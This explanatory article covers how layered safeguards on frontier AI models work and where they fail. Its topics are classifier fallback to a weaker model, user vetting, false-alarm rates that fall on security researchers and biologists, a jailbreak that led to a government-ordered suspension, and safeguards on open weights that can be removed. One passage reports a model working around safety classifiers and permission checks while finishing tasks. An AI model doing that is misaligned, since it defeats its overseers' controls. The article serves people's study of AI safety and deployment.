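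Vetting users gives the operator information that no filter can get from the text of a request. Suppose two people ask for code that exploits the same flaw in a hospital's software. One works for the hospital and needs to prove that the flaw is serious, while the other wants to steal patient records. If their requests are worded identically, even a perfect classifier has to treat them alike, and the operator can tell them apart only by finding out who they are.

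Anthropic also offers narrower access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for people to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it. They get some of the model's skill at finding flaws but can't prompt it freely.

Users with fewer blocks are still monitored. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. It is also introducing a system that stores this data on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated monitoring continues there, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets and patient data, but it also means that a colleague may be the first person to investigate if someone at a vetted company misuses the model.

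OpenAI divides access in a similar way. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a public model that refuses advanced cyber requests and a plan to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. By November, OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. It is unclear from the name whether GPT-6 Cyber is a separately trained model or Astra with different safeguards, which would make it a case of removable layers.

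### What happens when a filter fires

If the hospital's engineer asks Fable for the exploit, the classifiers flag the request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the service tells users when this happens. Since August, biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. It makes a false alarm less harmful than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

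One can use Anthropic's own benchmarks to estimate how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, so the 5.1-point gap presumably comes mostly from tasks that the safeguards passed to Opus 4.8. For the 5.2 versions, the gap on a test of scientific computing was only 0.7 points. But the fallback doesn't work everywhere. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened.

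The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is much weaker than Mythos 5, but it isn't harmless and still needs safeguards of its own. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and Mythos 5 scored 10.75 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack on a browser component. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

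At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions, on average, had a fallback. The burden could still be very uneven. If 3% of sessions were security work and all of them triggered a fallback, along with 1% of other sessions, the overall rate would still be just under 4%. The complaints fit that pattern. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* quotes developers who could not get Fable 5 to check financial software for flaws, and a biologist who said that a greeting was enough to trigger a fallback. These are anecdotes from the first day or so, but they come from the people for whom the model's extra ability would matter most.

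According to iTnews, one of Fable 5's launch safeguards made the model less useful when it detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model, with no fallback and no notice. Secrecy makes a filter harder to probe, since a tester can't tell which requests trigger it. But a researcher flagged by mistake gets poor answers without knowing that a filter caused them, so the developer is less likely to hear about false alarms.

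### Repairs after release

Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Insider's *Власти США потребовали от Anthropic закрыть иностранцам доступ к двум ИИ-моделям* reports that to comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the demonstration had found only a few known and fairly simple flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

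Over 1,000 hours of outside testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the government's finding, because a technique can work on one kind of request and fail on the rest. By 1 July, about three weeks after the launch, Anthropic had a new classifier ready and was bringing the models back. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques.

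Anthropic has since put more effort into reducing false alarms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and restricted content over several weeks, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's later account applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research still go to Opus, so a working biologist may have noticed much less improvement than the figure suggests.

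Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1. Part of this further reduction came from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code and Fable 5 was not. That part would have occurred even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that total blocks fell by about a further 55%, with cyber blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. A more accurate classifier or a higher threshold could explain the drop, and only the miss rate can distinguish the two.

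### Why evaluators test with the layers off

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it. Evaluators who test only the finished product can't tell which, so they can't predict what would happen if the filter failed. Testing only the bare model doesn't show them what answers the public gets. For both reasons, Anthropic tests three versions.

| Version | Safeguards in force | What the test measures |
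|---|---|---|
| Fable | safety training and all classifiers | the public product |
| Mythos | safety training, with some classifiers relaxed or off | what vetted users get |
| Helpful-only | none | what the model can do when it doesn't refuse |

The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. The model's training still makes it refuse many harmful requests, which could hide dangerous knowledge in a test. The experts who assessed the model's help with biological and chemical weapons therefore generally used an early helpful-only version. That version still refused occasionally, but Anthropic doesn't think this changed the conclusions.

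The cyber results show how much the model and the product can differ. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 scored 11.80 on ExploitBench and built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox. Anthropic didn't publish these scores for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber tests, so Opus 4.8 performed the tasks instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no cyber advantage over Opus 4.8.

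This conclusion holds for requests that the classifiers catch. If one gets through, the user gets help from a model that scores 11.80, not 5.56. The benchmark tasks are also not disguised. To test the safeguards against people who hide their purpose, Anthropic commissioned tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. It found no critical-severity bypass, and describes a bypass as extremely difficult but not impossible.

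The model, like its users, might get around a layer. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish a task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

### A risk judgement that depends on the layer

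In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The September assessment of Mythos 5.1 has the same two parts, which depend on the safeguards to very different degrees.

For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training. It rates the risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible because of its protections: live classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards and intelligence work to find weaknesses, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. None of these makes the model itself less capable. Anthropic needs the security against theft because a thief would get the model without the classifiers.

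Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, citing its poor strategic judgement, few original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Those weaknesses would remain if someone stole the weights. The safeguards provide extra margin, but Anthropic's judgement does not depend on them.

Relying on the layer can also reduce what outsiders learn about the model. According to the system card, when protections already keep a risk low, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed the relevant threshold. This saves effort on a question that doesn't immediately affect the release, but a government or insurer would need that discussion to judge how bad a failure of the classifiers could be.

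### Models that run on someone else's computer

Anthropic can change a classifier for every user at once because it controls the servers the model runs on. Whoever runs a downloadable model chooses its layers. An operator of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can put gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it, use another company's guard or use none. If the supplier ships safe behaviour as an unmerged adapter, the operator can leave the adapter out.

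The suppliers accept this in their documents. In its model card for Llama 3.1 (2024), Meta states that the model is not meant to run in isolation and that developers should add safeguards such as Llama Guard. The licence also prohibits certain uses, but it can't stop a program from running. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that once the weights are released, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that determined attackers could train the model to stop refusing.

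Testing a model with its layers off therefore matters even more when the model is downloadable, because any user can run it that way. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested a copy that it had trained to be as harmful as possible, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its "High" level of biological or cyber capability. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic released the weights of Mythos 5.1, the model could not keep its low rating for known weapons, because that rating depends on classifiers that a downloader wouldn't have to run.

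Apple's on-device model lies between these cases. It runs on the user's phone or computer, but Apple controls the software around it. According to Apple's 2025 developer documentation for its Foundation Models framework, guardrails check both the prompt and the answer. An app can request a more permissive setting for transforming potentially sensitive text, such as summarising a violent news report, but the model may still refuse because of its own training. App developers can also train low-rank adapters, though like other adapters, each one works with only one version of the model.

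In this arrangement, an app developer can change the model's behaviour but can't replace Apple's guardrails. This division is sensible because training on harmless data can weaken the adapted model's refusals, but it doesn't alter a filter outside the model. The filter may still do worse on the adapted model's answers if their style is unfamiliar. Fixes also take longer than on a server if each device has to install an update first.

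### Should the capability stay in the model?

Instead of adding a removable layer, developers could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the base model, for instance by leaving it out of the training data. If that worked, anyone who stole or downloaded the model would get a less dangerous one. However, the model would also be less useful to the hospital's engineer, and no verification programme could restore the missing skill by changing a setting.

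Such specialists do benefit. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 got roughly twice its predecessor's results when searching the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so this isn't an independent trial, but attackers can no longer use the flaws Mozilla repairs.

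Anyone who has the model can use the same skill to find flaws. The case for a removable layer is therefore strongest where defenders gain a lot from the capability and the developer can keep the weights secure. It is weaker for biological weapons, where a single miss could do irreparable harm and a vaccine can take far longer to produce than a software patch. Anthropic's rules partly reflect this difference, since Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws but most biology research still goes to a weaker model.
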